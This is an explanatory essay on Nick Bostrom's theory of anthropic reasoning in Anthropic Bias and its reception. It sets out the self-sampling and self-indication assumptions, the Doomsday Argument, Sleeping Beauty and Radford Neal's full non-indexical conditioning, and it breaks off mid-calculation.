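# The reception of Bostrom's Anthropic Bias and the rival theories of anthropic reasoning that followed

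## The theory set out in Anthropic Bias

Anthropic reasoning is the attempt to draw sound conclusions from evidence that could be gathered only if observers existed in a suitable place. The cosmologist Brandon Carter named the subject in 1974 when he introduced the "anthropic principle", though the reasoning applies to observers of any kind, not only humans. Other writers then coined their own anthropic principles, more than thirty by the philosopher Nick Bostrom's count, and many had little to do with Carter's idea. In *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom (2002) tried to replace them with one general theory. He argues largely through short imaginary cases, some his own and some older, and later writers have tested rival theories on the same cases.

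### Observation selection effects and freak observers

Bostrom begins with an example from the astronomer Arthur Eddington, in which someone nets a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. The catch is good evidence that the pond holds few small fish if the net can catch fish of every size, but not if small fish slip through the mesh. An observation selection effect is a bias of this kind that comes from the observer instead of the instrument. For example, every observer will look back on a planet where intelligent life evolved, whether such life evolves on most planets like Earth or on extremely few. Its evolution on Earth therefore fits both hypotheses equally well, provided that both make it likely for intelligent life to arise somewhere.

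Cosmology raises a harder problem, which Bostrom describes in the book's third chapter, *Anthropic Principles*. He uses the term "Big World theory" for any theory on which the universe is so large and random that every possible human observation very probably occurs somewhere. Black holes emit radiation at random, and each has a minute probability of emitting any given object, even a human brain in a particular state. With enough black holes, brains will appear in every possible state. These freak observers, as Bostrom calls them, include brains that seem to remember reading an instrument that never existed.

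Now take two Big World theories. On T1 the temperature of the cosmic background radiation is 2.7 kelvin, the value that astronomers measure. On T2 it is 3.1 kelvin. Let E be the statement that someone observes 2.7 kelvin. By Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising probabilities given new evidence, E can favour T1 over T2 only if E is more probable on T1. Yet E has a probability close to 1 on both theories, on T1 because ordinary astronomers get that reading, and on T2 because some freak observer somewhere seems to get it. The measurement therefore gives no reason to prefer T1, and the same argument applies to every other measurement in every science. Bostrom takes this to be absurd, since cosmologists do test their theories, and looks for the rule that allows them to do so.

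### The self-sampling assumption

*Self-Locating Belief in Big Worlds* (Bostrom 2002) sets out the two steps of the solution for this problem alone. The first step is to describe the evidence more fully. Astronomers know that someone observes 2.7 kelvin, and they also know that they themselves do. The latter is a self-locating or indexical belief, which is a belief about who, where or when one is rather than about what the world contains.

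The second step is a rule for weighing such evidence, the self-sampling assumption (SSA). Under SSA, observers should reason as if they had been randomly selected from a set of observers called their reference class, such as all humans or all intelligent beings. SSA is only a way to assign probabilities, and Bostrom does not claim that people were actually placed in the world at random.

Under SSA, the probability that *we* should observe 2.7 kelvin equals the fraction of our reference class that observes it. On T1, almost everyone who makes the measurement competently observes this value. On T2, only observers who suffer from a rare illusion or live in a very untypical place do. If the fraction on T2 is, say, a trillionth of the fraction on T1, two theories that were equally probable beforehand end up at odds of a trillion to one in favour of T1. We might still be freak observers, but ordinary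 observers outnumber them so heavily that the possibility makes no practical difference.

Bostrom also supports the self-sampling assumption (SSA) with thought experiments, beginning in the fourth chapter. If nine-tenths of the cells in a dungeon are blue, a prisoner who cannot tell the colour of his own should be 90 per cent confident that it is blue. SSA also has everyday uses, such as explaining why drivers often feel that they are in the slow lane. They are often right, because at any moment more drivers are in slow lanes than in fast ones.

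### The Doomsday Argument

SSA has a more disturbing consequence for the future of humanity. Carter noticed it first but did not publish it, and the philosopher John Leslie first stated it clearly in print in 1989. Bostrom explains the logic with an urn that is equally likely to hold ten balls or a million, numbered from 1 upwards. Someone draws a ball at random and it is number 7. The chance of drawing that ball was one in ten if the urn holds ten balls and one in a million if it holds a million, so the urn almost certainly (99.999 per cent) holds ten.

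The Doomsday Argument puts people in the place of balls. The statistician Radford Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, works it with convenient numbers. Either 10¹¹ humans will ever live, because humanity soon destroys itself, or 10¹⁴ will, because it colonises the galaxy. Ordinary evidence about wars, asteroids and the like leaves the two equally probable. A person alive today has a birth rank of about 6 × 10¹⁰, which means that roughly 60 billion humans came earlier. With all humans as the reference class, SSA makes the probability of having exactly that rank 1/10¹¹ on the first hypothesis and 1/10¹⁴ on the second. Bayes' theorem then gives

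P(10¹⁴ humans | rank) = (½ × 10⁻¹⁴) / (½ × 10⁻¹¹ + ½ × 10⁻¹⁴) ≈ 0.001

The chance of a long future has dropped from a half to about one in a thousand. Bostrom's own illustration starts more hopefully, with a 5 per cent probability that humans will total 200 billion and a 95 per cent probability that they will total 200 trillion. Taking birth rank into account raises the probability of the smaller total from 5 to about 98 per cent. Leslie stresses that the argument shifts probabilities without establishing a particular date. Someone who began with overwhelming confidence in a long future could remain fairly confident.

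Bostrom believes that the argument fails, but he spends a chapter rejecting objections to it that he considers bad. The last of these objections became the main rival to his own view.

### The self-indication assumption

According to the self-indication assumption (SIA), one's own existence favours hypotheses in proportion to the number of observers they imply. If two hypotheses are otherwise equally probable and one implies twice as many observers, SIA gives it twice the credence (degree of belief, from 0 to 1). In the Doomsday case, SIA multiplies the odds on the larger population by a thousand. The birth rank then divides them by a thousand, so the two hypotheses are equally probable again. The two factors cancel exactly whatever the population sizes. The cancellation requires both SSA and SIA, so SSA+SIA is a clear name for the position, though many later writers call the combination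 simply "SIA".

The two positions also differ on the Sleeping Beauty problem. On Sunday Beauty learns the whole procedure. Experimenters will put her to sleep that evening and wake her on Monday without telling her what day it is. Later on Monday they will tell her the day, put her back to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands tails, they will erase her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. If it lands heads, they will do neither. What credence should she have in heads when she wakes?

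Suppose the reference class consists of Sleeping Beauty's awakenings in the experiment. She wakes once if the coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and every awakening feels the same. Under SSA without SIA, she is therefore certain to have the same evidence whichever way the coin lands, and her credence in heads stays at 1/2. The philosopher David Lewis defended this answer on the grounds that she already knew she would wake, so she learned nothing new by waking. SSA+SIA doubles the weight of tails because tails produces twice as many awakenings, and her credence in heads falls to 1/3. The philosopher Adam Elga argued for 1/3, since only a third of the awakenings would follow heads over a long run of such experiments.

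Bostrom rejects SIA because of his Presumptuous Philosopher case. In the year 2100, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates. Both make the universe finite, but one implies a trillion trillion observers and the other a trillion trillion trillion. The physical considerations are evenly balanced, and a simple experiment will decide the matter. A philosopher tells the physicists that they needn't run it, because SIA already makes the second theory about a trillion times more likely. Knowledge of birth rank cannot cancel the shift here, because nobody knows their rank among all the observers in the cosmos. Bostrom finds the philosopher's confidence unacceptable. He adds that SIA would make it certain, without any empirical investigation, that the universe is infinite, if that hypothesis had any nonzero prior probability.

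He also argues that SIA would be correct if a messenger had picked someone at random from all *possible* observers and reported whether that person existed. Our own situation is different because the messenger could have reported that the person did not exist, whereas nobody can find out that they themselves do not exist. The physicist Ken Olum defends SIA against these arguments.

### From observers to observer-moments

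Without SIA, Bostrom still has to deal with the Doomsday shift, and in the ninth chapter, *Paradoxes of the Self-Sampling Assumption*, he draws stranger results from SSA. Adam and Eve, the only people so far, know that if they have a child they will have billions of descendants. Under SSA, they would be so unlikely to find themselves among the first two of billions of people that Eve can put her risk of pregnancy below one in a billion. In a second version, Adam firmly resolves to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past the cave, and he can then be nearly certain that one will. Bostrom argues that Adam has no magical powers and would in fact be disappointed, but he still finds it troubling that Adam could rationally expect the deer.

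In these cases, as in the Doomsday Argument, the hypotheses differ in how many observers they imply. SSA causes no trouble where the number is fixed, so in the tenth chapter, *Observation Selection Theory*, Bostrom looks for a way to treat the variable cases differently. He finds one by dividing observers into observer-moments, each a brief stretch of one observer's existence. The strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) applies SSA to these units, so that one should treat one's present observer-moment as a random draw from all the observer-moments in its reference class. A man with no memory who spends two hours in Room 1 and one hour in Room 2 should thus always give probability 2/3 to being in Room 1.

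A case called Incubator illustrates what the change makes possible. In an otherwise empty world, a machine tosses a fair coin. On heads it creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. On tails it creates only the black-bearded man. Each man knows these rules and spends an hour in the dark, then an hour with the light on and a mirror. Each hour of each man's time counts as one observer-moment. If all of these moments belong to one reference class, then "I see that my beard is black" is true of one moment in four on heads and one in two on tails. A man who sees a black beard should therefore lower his credence in heads from 1/2 to 1/3. This shift toward the outcome with fewer people is a small-scale version of the shift in the Doomsday argument.

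If the reference class instead includes only observers at the moment they see a black beard, everyone in it sees a black beard whichever way the coin fell, so the credence in heads remains 1/2.

An obvious objection is that the man could work out, while still in the dark, that heads has probability 1/3 if his beard is black, so he should adopt that figure when the light comes on. Bostrom replies that the man has lost information as well as gained it. He can no longer truly think "this is a moment at which I do not know my beard colour", and "this moment" now refers to a different moment. He therefore does not have to simply update from his earlier state. On this reply, he may use different reference classes at different moments, but he is not required to.

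### The Observation Equation and the open reference class

Bostrom condenses the theory into a formula that he calls the Observation Equation. It gives the credence that an observer-moment *a* should have in a hypothesis *h* on evidence *e*:

Pₐ(h | e) = (1/γ) × Σ [ Pₐ(wₛ) / |Oₛ ∩ O(wₛ)| ], with the sum over every *s* in Oₕ ∩ Oₑ

The symbols have these meanings:

- Pₐ is the probability function of *a*, the observer-moment doing the reasoning.
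- Oₕ and Oₑ are the classes of possible observer-moments of which *h* and *e* are true, and ∩ marks the overlap of two classes.
- *s* stands for each observer-moment in the sum in turn.
- wₛ is the possible world that contains *s*, and Pₐ(wₛ) is the prior probability of that world.
- O(wₛ) is the class of all observer-moments in that world.
- Oₛ is the reference class of *s*, and the vertical bars count members, so |Oₛ ∩ O(wₛ)| is the number of observer-moments in the world of *s* that belong to its reference class.
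- γ is the same sum taken over every *s* in Oₑ, which makes the probabilities add up to 1.

One divides each possible world's prior probability equally among the members of the reference class in it. One then adds up the shares that fit the evidence and finds what proportion of the total also fits the hypothesis.

The equation works with any reference class, but the result of the Doomsday Argument depends on which one is used. For simplicity, let each human count as one observer-moment, so that exactly one has the rank 6 × 10¹⁰ in each world. If the reference class includes all humans, the shares for the small and large worlds are ½ ÷ 10¹¹ and ½ ÷ 10¹⁴, and the large world has a probability of 0.001, as in the original argument. If the class includes only the first 10¹¹ humans, both shares are ½ ÷ 10¹¹ and the large world's probability stays at 1/2. Incubator suggests a reason for excluding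 people who live much later: they already know that humanity did not die out early, so they are not facing the same question.

Bostrom sets some limits on the choice of reference class. The narrowest possible class contains only observer-moments indistinguishable from one's own. This brings back the freak-observer problem, because everyone in the class would have the same reading of 2.7 kelvin on either theory. He illustrates the fault with an example of three rooms. On one theory, two rooms hold black-bearded men and one holds a white-bearded man; on the other, the numbers are reversed. A man who sees that his beard is black ought to lean towards the first theory. The class of all three men gives that theory a probability of 2/3, but the narrowest class leaves it at 1/2. The widest class, that of all observers, leads to the Adam and Eve results, which Bostrom takes as a reason to avoid it.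 He concedes that someone like Leslie, who is willing to accept such results, may keep the widest class and the Doomsday Argument with it.

Bostrom suspects that a subjective element will remain within these limits, as it does when reasonable people start from different prior probabilities. Neal rejects the comparison, arguing that a prior expresses a belief about the world and a choice of reference class does not. Bostrom thinks the freedom to choose a reference class also explains the disagreement over Sleeping Beauty, which he discusses in the final chapter, *Observation Selection Theory Applied*. If her reference class contains only her awakenings in a single experiment, the equation gives a probability of 1/2 for heads. If it contains all her moments in the experiment, from Sunday on, the answer is 2/5, and if it also includes a great many outside observers, the answer approaches 1/3.

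Bostrom proposes judging anthropic arguments by how much they depend on the choice of reference class. Almost any class slightly wider than the narrowest one is enough to dismiss freak observers, so he considers that conclusion scientifically solid. The Doomsday Argument depends on a class that a reasonable person may decline to use, so he calls the argument inconclusive.

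## Reviews, the dispute with Ken Olum and the book's standing

Reviewers praised *Anthropic Bias*, but its theory met more resistance from physicists and philosophers who reached other conclusions about the same puzzles. Bostrom's website for the book lists five reviews. The philosopher Neil Manson wrote one for *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* in 2003, Christian Wüthrich one for *Philosophy of Science* in 2004, and Wouter Meijs one for a journal on the history and philosophy of modern physics in 2005. The Belgrade astronomer Milan Ćirković wrote the other two, in 2002 and 2003.

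The website quotes only praise. Wüthrich recommends the book to "everyone in philosophy of science", and Meijs thinks it sheds new light on problems from traffic to Sleeping Beauty. Ćirković calls it "a wonderful achievement" and says its worst fault is that it is too short. He was not a neutral judge, since he had already argued against the self-indication assumption (SIA) in a 2001 paper and co-wrote the 2003 reply to Olum with Bostrom.

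### Manson's objections

Manson also recommends the book, and he agrees with Bostrom that SIA is wrong. His criticisms concern fine-tuning, the apparent fact that life could not have existed if certain features of physics had been slightly different. For example, if the early universe had expanded slightly faster, no galaxies would have formed. Some people take this as evidence of a designer, and others as evidence of a multiverse, a vast collection of universes with varying physics, a few of which would suit life by chance.

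Bostrom points out that improbability alone cannot make fine-tuning surprising, because any particular lifeless universe would be just as improbable. He then drops "surprisingness" as a test of what needs explaining. Manson thinks this is too soon, because fine-tuning does count as surprising on Bostrom's own sketch of surprise once one considers the hypothesis of a designer. Manson would have liked Bostrom to address whether scientists may then let the wish for an alternative to design guide their theories. His complaint is about a gap in the book's treatment of fine-tuning and does not affect the self-sampling assumption (SSA).

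Manson's other, more fundamental objection is to Bostrom's rule that the more specific evidence must prevail when it leads to a different conclusion from the less specific. Bostrom uses this rule to deal with freak observers, replacing "someone observes 2.7 kelvin" with the more specific "we observe 2.7 kelvin". Yet his defence of the multiverse seems to need the opposite rule, because a multiverse makes it likelier that *some* universe suits life, but arguably no likelier that *this* one does. Manson concludes that Bostrom's rule is false and offers a counterexample. A demographer reads that three named film stars died in one week and uses the number of deaths to estimate the death rate among stars. Manson says the deaths of those particular people are independent of the death rate, so Bostrom's rule would forbid a sound estimate.

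The counterexample fails because the named deaths are evidence about the rate. If there are *n* stars and each has a probability *r* of dying in a given week, the probability that exactly those three die is r³(1 − r)ⁿ⁻³. The probability that some three die is that expression times the number of ways to choose three stars from *n*. That number does not depend on *r*, so it cancels when different rates are compared. With 1,000 stars, either description of the evidence favours a weekly rate of 3 in 1,000 over a rate of 1 in 1,000 by about 3.7 to 1.

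The conflict over the multiverse needs a separate answer, which Bostrom's theory can supply. Suppose that a single universe would have a one-in-a-million chance of suiting life, that a multiverse would be certain to contain life somewhere, and that the two hypotheses are equally probable beforehand. The more specific, self-locating evidence, "we observe a universe that suits life", rules out every case in which a single universe turned out lifeless. Under the Observation Equation, it therefore favours the multiverse by a million to one. Manson's objection still applies only for those who think that "this universe" refers to something independently of our being in it.

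### Olum's case for the self-indication assumption

None of this threatened Bostrom's rejection of SIA. The main challenge on that point came from the physicist Ken Olum, who was answering the doctoral thesis behind the book. Olum (2000), in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, accepts SSA but argues that one must first take account of the fact that one exists at all. If hypothesis *h* implies T(*h*) people in total, existence multiplies its probability by T(*h*), and having one particular birth rank multiplies it by 1/T(*h*):

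P(h | I exist and have this rank) ∝ P(h) × T(h) × 1/T(h) = P(h)

In Bostrom's illustration, the total number of people who will ever live is either 200 billion or 200 trillion. Counting one's own existence as evidence raises the probability of the larger total from 95 to about 99.995 per cent, and then taking one's birth rank into account lowers it back to 95. The risk of an early end is therefore whatever the ordinary evidence about wars and asteroids suggests.

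The dispute is about whether existence counts as evidence in this way, not about the arithmetic. Olum examines the question with a case called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You know this, and you find that your room is one of the first ten. Without SIA, your credence in heads starts at 1/2, and the low room number raises it to 0.99. With SIA, your credence in tails starts at 0.99, and the room number lowers it to 1/2.

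Olum compares two experiments with a large pool of volunteers. If the experimenter guarantees you a room whichever way the coin lands, you learn nothing by finding yourself in one. If she fills the rooms at random, your selection is strong evidence for tails, because she picks a hundred times as many people on tails as on heads. He argues that God's Coin Toss resembles the random experiment because everyone in the rooms can reason in the same way. A guarantee could not cover everyone, since at least 990 of the thousand people created on tails would not have existed on heads. Bostrom had objected that nobody can discover their own non-existence. Olum replies that a volunteer sitting in a numbered room also knows already that the experimenter picked her, and her selection is still evidence for tails.

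He adds that rejecting SIA produces an odd jump. Suppose ten billion people are created if a fair coin lands tails, and fewer if it lands heads. With SIA, your credence in heads falls smoothly towards zero as the number of people created on heads shrinks. Without SIA, your credence stays at 1/2 even if heads would create only one person, but drops to zero if heads would create nobody.

SIA also avoids some of the problems with choosing a reference class. Suppose ten humans are created if a fair coin lands heads, and ten humans and 990 chimpanzees if it lands tails. Without SIA, a human's credence in heads is 0.99 if chimpanzees belong to the reference class and 1/2 if they don't. With SIA, it is 1/2 either way. Olum finds it strange that the mental abilities of chimpanzees should matter to someone who knows they are not a chimpanzee.

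SIA has drawbacks of its own, which Olum accepts. The philosopher John Leslie had used the example of L. S. Marochnik's theory that planets form only at a certain distance from the centre of the galaxy. The Sun lies near that distance, which seems to support the theory. Suppose that a rival theory puts planets everywhere and implies a hundred times as many observers. SIA first favours the rival by a hundred to one, and the Sun's position then only restores equal odds. Olum admits that this result is counterintuitive.

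Olum accepts that the Presumptuous Philosopher is right, provided the two theories are equally likely before one counts observers. If a single agreed theory implied that some universes were a trillion times larger than others, everyone would expect to be in a large one, and he thinks the same reasoning should apply to rival theories. But he doubts that the two theories start out equally likely. Suppose a stranger promises you ten dollars tomorrow for one dollar today. You refuse, and you would also refuse if the promise were ten million dollars, so your trust must shrink at least as fast as the promise grows. Perhaps a theory should likewise lose prior probability in proportion to the size of the universe it proposes, which would cancel the larger theory's trillion-to-one advantage.

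### The reply to Olum

Bostrom and Ćirković answered Olum in *The Doomsday Argument and the Self-Indication Assumption* (2003). They call his suggested penalty on large universes the "OLUM-prior" and find no good reason for it. They argue that simplicity in science means few independent assumptions, and that a simple theory may imply a vast amount of matter. Cosmologists are not reluctant to believe in enormous or infinite universes. In any case, the thought experiment stipulates that the two theories start out roughly equally probable.

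Bostrom and Ćirković then change the example so that the penalty cannot help. In Presumptuous Philosopher II, two theories agree about the size of the universe, but one implies a trillion times as many observers in the same space. The philosopher bets ten thousand dollars against one thousand that the more populous theory is true, and loses when an experiment favors the other theory. Because the experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of error, the philosopher still thinks the populous theory is a million times likelier and takes the same bet again. A penalty on the number of observers would prevent this, but it would also cancel SIA and bring back the Doomsday Argument. They conclude that "SIA is a blind alley".

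The new example defeats a penalty based on size, but it gives less support to the charge that the philosopher is a fool, because the populous theory is false by stipulation. If there were many worlds, half of each kind, and a philosopher placed this bet in every civilisation, nearly all the philosophers would win, because nearly all would live in the populous worlds. If one counts worlds instead of philosophers, the bet would lose in half of them. The story does not settle which count should guide a single philosopher's credence, and that is the original disagreement over SIA. In their closing summary, Bostrom and Ćirković also rest the case against SIA on the Presumptuous Philosopher alone, which does not refute Olum's argument from symmetry.

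Bostrom and Ćirković do respond to Olum's complaint about quantum mechanics. On the many-worlds interpretation, every possible outcome of a quantum event occurs in some branch. God's Coin Toss would then create both groups of people, and the argument for heads would fail. Olum thinks it absurd that the risk of disaster should depend on an interpretation of physics. Bostrom and Ćirković see an opportunity to test the interpretations. Suppose that an early quantum event almost always leads to a world with 10¹⁰ observers, but has a probability of 10⁻³⁰ of leading to one with 10⁵⁰. If only one outcome occurs, it would be astonishing to find ourselves in the more crowded world. If both occur, almost all observers are in that world, even after weighting each branch by its probability. Finding ourselves there would therefore be strong evidence for many worlds.

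Other authors disputed narrower points. In *Is Many Likelier Than Few?* (2001), Ćirković objected that SIA favours a hypothesis with 10⁹⁹ observers in a single planetary system, which the limits on available energy rule out. But SIA only multiplies prior probabilities, so it cannot favour a physically impossible hypothesis, whose prior is zero. The philosopher Bradley Monton argued that the Doomsday Argument works even for people who do not know their birth rank. If so, the argument could also cancel SIA in the Presumptuous Philosopher case. *No doomsday argument without knowledge of birth rank* (Bradley 2005) defends Bostrom and argues that Monton's attempt fails.

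### Hartle and Srednicki against typicality

Olum kept SSA and added to it. The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki rejected the idea behind SSA, though they were criticizing fellow cosmologists and did not mention Bostrom's book. In *Are We Typical?* (2007), they imagine a theory on which intelligent beings live in the atmosphere of Jupiter and greatly outnumber humans. It would be absurd to reject this theory merely because it makes humans untypical. Yet anyone who reasons "I might have been a jovian" will multiply its probability by H/(H + J), where H is the number of humans and J the number of jovians. They call this reasoning the "selection fallacy" because no physical process picked us at random from all the intelligent beings in the solar system.

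SSA+SIA avoids the problem in this example. SIA multiplies the theory's probability by H + J, which leaves a factor of H regardless of the number of jovians. Bostrom can also avoid the problem by leaving jovians out of the reference class.

Their second model divides the two sides more sharply. A universe passes through a number of cycles, each of them red or blue, and each cycle has the same chance of containing an observer. On one theory all the cycles are red, and on the other only some are. Hartle and Srednicki hold that an observer who sees red has learned only that at least one red cycle contains an observer, which has the probability

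1 − (1 − p)ᴿ

where *p* is the chance of an observer in any one cycle and *R* is the number of red cycles. Take a hundred cycles, of which the second theory makes ten red, and let the theories start out equal. If *p* is one in a million, seeing red gives the all-red theory a probability of about 0.91. If *p* is 0.9, both theories make it almost certain that someone sees red, and the probability stays at about 0.5. Someone who reasons as a typical observer gets roughly 0.91 in both cases, because everyone sees red on one theory and about a tenth of observers do on the other.

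The second result is the freak-observer problem again. Hartle and Srednicki accept that our data cannot distinguish between theories on which those data are certain to occur somewhere, however rare they are on some of the theories. Bostrom built his theory to avoid this conclusion. Hartle and Srednicki cite Neal as an earlier critic of typicality, and his rule, like theirs, conditions on the existence of someone with one's data.

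The physicist Don Page, one of their targets, replied within months in *Typicality Defended* (2007). He imagines a universe in which one region contains an observer with data D₁ and 999 regions contain observers with data D₂. Both D₁ and D₂ are certain to exist, so their probabilities of existing add up to 2. But no observer has both sets of data, so the probabilities of *observing* each should add up to 1, which makes them 0.001 and 0.999. Page agrees that nothing selected us at random, and compares the assumption of random selection to a useful fiction in quantum mechanics. Believers in many worlds think that all outcomes occur, yet they calculate as if chance selected one.

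Page quotes Bostrom's strong self-sampling assumption (SSSA) with approval, though he wants one reference class containing all observer-moments, which Bostrom avoids. *Boltzmann babies in the proper time measure* (2007) makes the practical objection that Hartle and Srednicki's rule would end experimental science. Under their rule, a second laboratory would make the results from both less conclusive, because it would give an improbable reading another chance to occur somewhere.

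These replies show that we need some rule for self-locating evidence, but not that we are typical of any particular class. *Three Aspects of Typicality in Multiverse Cosmology* (2016) argues that physicists cannot simply assume typicality, but cannot ignore it either, because it changes what a theory predicts. The red and blue cycles remain a test case. *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* (2024) reworks the model and distinguishes the event that *we* exist and see red from the event that someone does.

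### Bostrom's hybrid answer to Sleeping Beauty

Bostrom meanwhile revised his own view of Sleeping Beauty. The book had traced the disagreement to different choices of reference class. Bostrom (2006), in *Sleeping beauty and self-location*, argues that both of the usual answers are wrong and proposes a "hybrid" of them. The three positions give these credences in heads:

| Position | When Beauty wakes | After she learns that it is Monday |
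|---|---|---|
| Elga | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Lewis | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Bostrom's hybrid | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Bostrom uses extreme versions of the case to show what he dislikes in Elga's and Lewis's reasoning. If tails leads to a million further awakenings instead of one, Beauty wakes almost certain, on Elga's reasoning, that the coin will land tails. Bostrom compares her to the Presumptuous Philosopher. On Lewis's reasoning, she becomes almost certain of heads as soon as she learns that it is Monday.

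Bostrom illustrates the second result with a bad bet. On Monday someone offers Beauty $1,000 if a fair coin lands heads ten times in a row, but she must pay $100,000 if it does not. She knows she will wake on about a million more days if she loses. Lewis's rule makes her more than 99 per cent confident of ten heads, so under it she should accept the bet, even though her chance of winning is less than one in a thousand.

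The hybrid model avoids both results, but it appears to break the standard rule for updating on evidence. When Beauty wakes, she splits her credence of 1/2 in tails equally between Monday and Tuesday. Her credence is then 1/2 in "heads and Monday" and 1/4 in "tails and Monday", so the probability of heads given that it is Monday is 2/3. Under the standard rule, she should move to 2/3 when she learns that it is Monday.

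Bostrom replies that the usual update does not apply. He counts five possible stages of Beauty instead of three. At three of them she does not know the day: Monday after heads, Monday after tails, and Tuesday after tails. At the other two, one for each result of the toss, she has just learned that it is Monday. The figure of 2/3 is conditional on "I am at a Monday stage and do not know the day", which is false once someone tells her the day. She has instead learned "I am at a stage where I know it is Monday". Her earlier self gave this probability zero, and the rule for updating gives no answer for such evidence, so she is free to assign 1/2.

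The reply makes the model consistent, but Beauty can still lose money for certain. Before she learns the day, she should be willing to risk $20 to win $10 on heads, in a bet that is cancelled if it is not Monday. After she learns that it is Monday, she should be willing to bet $15 on tails at even odds. If the coin lands heads, she wins $10 and loses $15. If it lands tails, she loses $20 and wins $15, so she ends up $5 poorer either way. *Sleeping Beauty should remain pure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, likewise objects that Bostrom fails to protect her from predictable losses, and that her earlier and later selves should not disagree in this way.

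In this model, Beauty's credence in heads when she wakes depends on how many times the experiment is run. It is 5/12 if she goes through it twice and cannot tell which run she is in, and it approaches 1/3 as the number of runs grows. Bostrom welcomes this because, over many runs, about a third of her actual awakenings would follow heads. But Olum had already complained that, without SIA, the odds for one toss depend on how many other tosses there are, and his complaint applies here too.

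The model also divides credence only among stages with the same evidence, which amounts to using the narrowest possible reference class. Neal objects to a class this narrow, and Bostrom had ruled it out as a general policy in his book because using it gives no way to dismiss freak observers.

### A standard source, even for the rule it rejects

The book's vocabulary has lasted better than its conclusions. As Ćirković noted, SIA's early supporters had not defined it precisely, and Bostrom, its critic, gave it a name and a definition. Its defenders, from Olum to those writing since 2021, have used that name, which makes the book convenient for both sides to cite.

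In an astronomy paper of June 2026, *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, Kipping (2026), for example, asks why self-replicating probes from other civilisations have not filled the universe, and cites a 2013 printing of *Anthropic Bias* for both SSA and SIA. In his model, probes make the galaxies they reach uninhabitable. If we know only that we live in an untouched region, SSA gives little reason to prefer one rate of probe launches over another, since observers exist only in such regions. SIA favours the rate that gives the most observers, which is reached when probes have taken over about 63 per cent of galaxies. There are few observers if civilisations and probes are both rare, and if both are common, the probes soon leave nowhere to live.

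Kipping thus draws his main anthropic result from a rule that the book he cites rejects. He also warns that the answer depends on which form of anthropic reasoning one adopts, and that no definitive theory exists.

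## Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning and its revision in 2026

Neal objects to reference classes because choosing one reflects, if anything, an ethical judgement about who counts. Suppose our descendants will colonise the galaxy only after putting computers in their brains. The Doomsday Argument makes colonisation very unlikely if we count such people as human, but it may not lower the odds at all if we don't. Neal finds it ridiculous that a view about who is human should change anyone's forecast of space travel. He adds that one could apply the self-sampling assumption (SSA) to intellectual communities instead of individuals. The argument would then make colonisation *more* likely, because the world had many such communities in the past, has one now, and would have many again if civilisation collapsed, while a galactic civilisation would probably remain one.

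### Conditioning on a whole memory

Neal's alternative, full non-indexical conditioning (FNC), needs no reference class. You condition on everything you remember, however trivial, but only in the form "someone with exactly these memories exists". You leave out the indexical fact that this person is you.

He illustrates the rule with an experiment. An experimenter recruits between 1 and 20 people, and you think each number equally likely. Each recruit goes alone to a room, tosses a coin three times and writes down the results. You write heads, tails, tails (HTT). How many recruits are there?

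It would be a mistake to condition only on the fact that *someone* wrote HTT. With *n* recruits, the probability of this is 1 − (7/8)ⁿ, which gives a posterior probability of 0.009 that there was one recruit and 0.069 that there were twenty. But you had to get some sequence, so the particular one you got should not be evidence about *n*. Your own recruitment should favour large numbers more strongly than this calculation does.

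FNC adds your hair colour, your school, your opinion of rice pudding and everything else you remember. Let ε be the minute chance that a given recruit matches you in all these respects. The chance that one of *n* recruits matches you and also writes HTT is then very nearly *n* × ε × 1/8. Since ε/8 is the same for every *n*, it cancels, and

P(n recruits | your memories) = n / (1 + 2 + … + 20) = n/210

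The probability that there is one recruit is now 0.005, and the probability that there are twenty is 0.095. Using the indexical fact that the experimenter picked *you* from a large pool gives the same answer, since the chance of that is also proportional to *n*. Neal concludes that ordinary problems don't need indexical information, because your memories already identify you.

### Why FNC agrees with SSA+SIA

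FNC usually gives the same results as combining SSA with the self-indication assumption (SIA). Suppose a hypothesis implies C observers in the reference class, D of whom have exactly your evidence. SIA multiplies the probability of the hypothesis by C. SSA multiplies it by D/C, the chance that a random member of the class has your evidence. Together they give

C × D/C = D

The size of the class cancels, as long as the class includes everyone who could have your evidence.

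FNC instead multiplies by the probability that *at least one* person has your evidence. If each of *n* observers has a chance ε of having it, this probability is 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is close to *n*ε when *n*ε is small. The expected value of D is *n*ε, so the two methods nearly agree in that case.

Full non-indexical conditioning (FNC) and SSA+SIA give different results when more than one person is likely to have your memories. In Olum's example, without the room numbers, a coin toss creates ten people on heads and a thousand on tails. If each person has a one-in-a-billion chance of having your memories, both methods favour tails by 100 to 1. If the chance is one in ten, the probability that someone has your memories is 0.65 on heads and almost 1 on tails. FNC then favours tails by only 1.5 to 1, while SSA+SIA still favours it by 100 to 1.

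In the Sleeping Beauty problem, FNC gives heads a credence of 1/3. No two awakenings are exactly alike. For example, a fly may crawl up the wall on Monday and down it on Tuesday. The precise experience Beauty is having has two chances to occur if the coin lands tails, because she wakes twice, and only one if it lands heads.

FNC also removes the Doomsday shift, because someone with your memories, including your knowledge of your birth rank, is equally likely to exist whether 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ humans will ever live. FNC reaches this result in one step, while SIA takes a route that the astronomer Lacki (2021) finds implausible. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki objects that nobody starts out thinking a galactic future 10²⁰ times likelier than extinction by 2100 and then returns to even odds on learning the date.

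### Beauty and the Prince

Neal tests such answers by imagining companions, other observers with the same information as you. He argues that if you and a reasonable friend know the same things, you should reach the same conclusion about the facts.

Suppose Beauty has a companion in the experiment, a Prince. The experimenters wake Beauty on Monday, and again on Tuesday only if the coin lands tails. They wake the Prince on both days however the coin lands, and erase his memory of Monday as they do hers. Beauty is awake on one of his two days if the coin landed heads, and on both if it landed tails, so when he wakes and finds her awake, his credence in heads is 1/3. Beauty knows everything he knows, yet if she applies SSA to her own awakenings, her credence is 1/2.

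They can agree by adopting a class that includes them both, but this changes the answer. Heads now produces three awakenings, one of them Beauty's, and tails produces four, two of them Beauty's. Her credence in heads is therefore

(1/3) / (1/3 + 2/4) = 2/5

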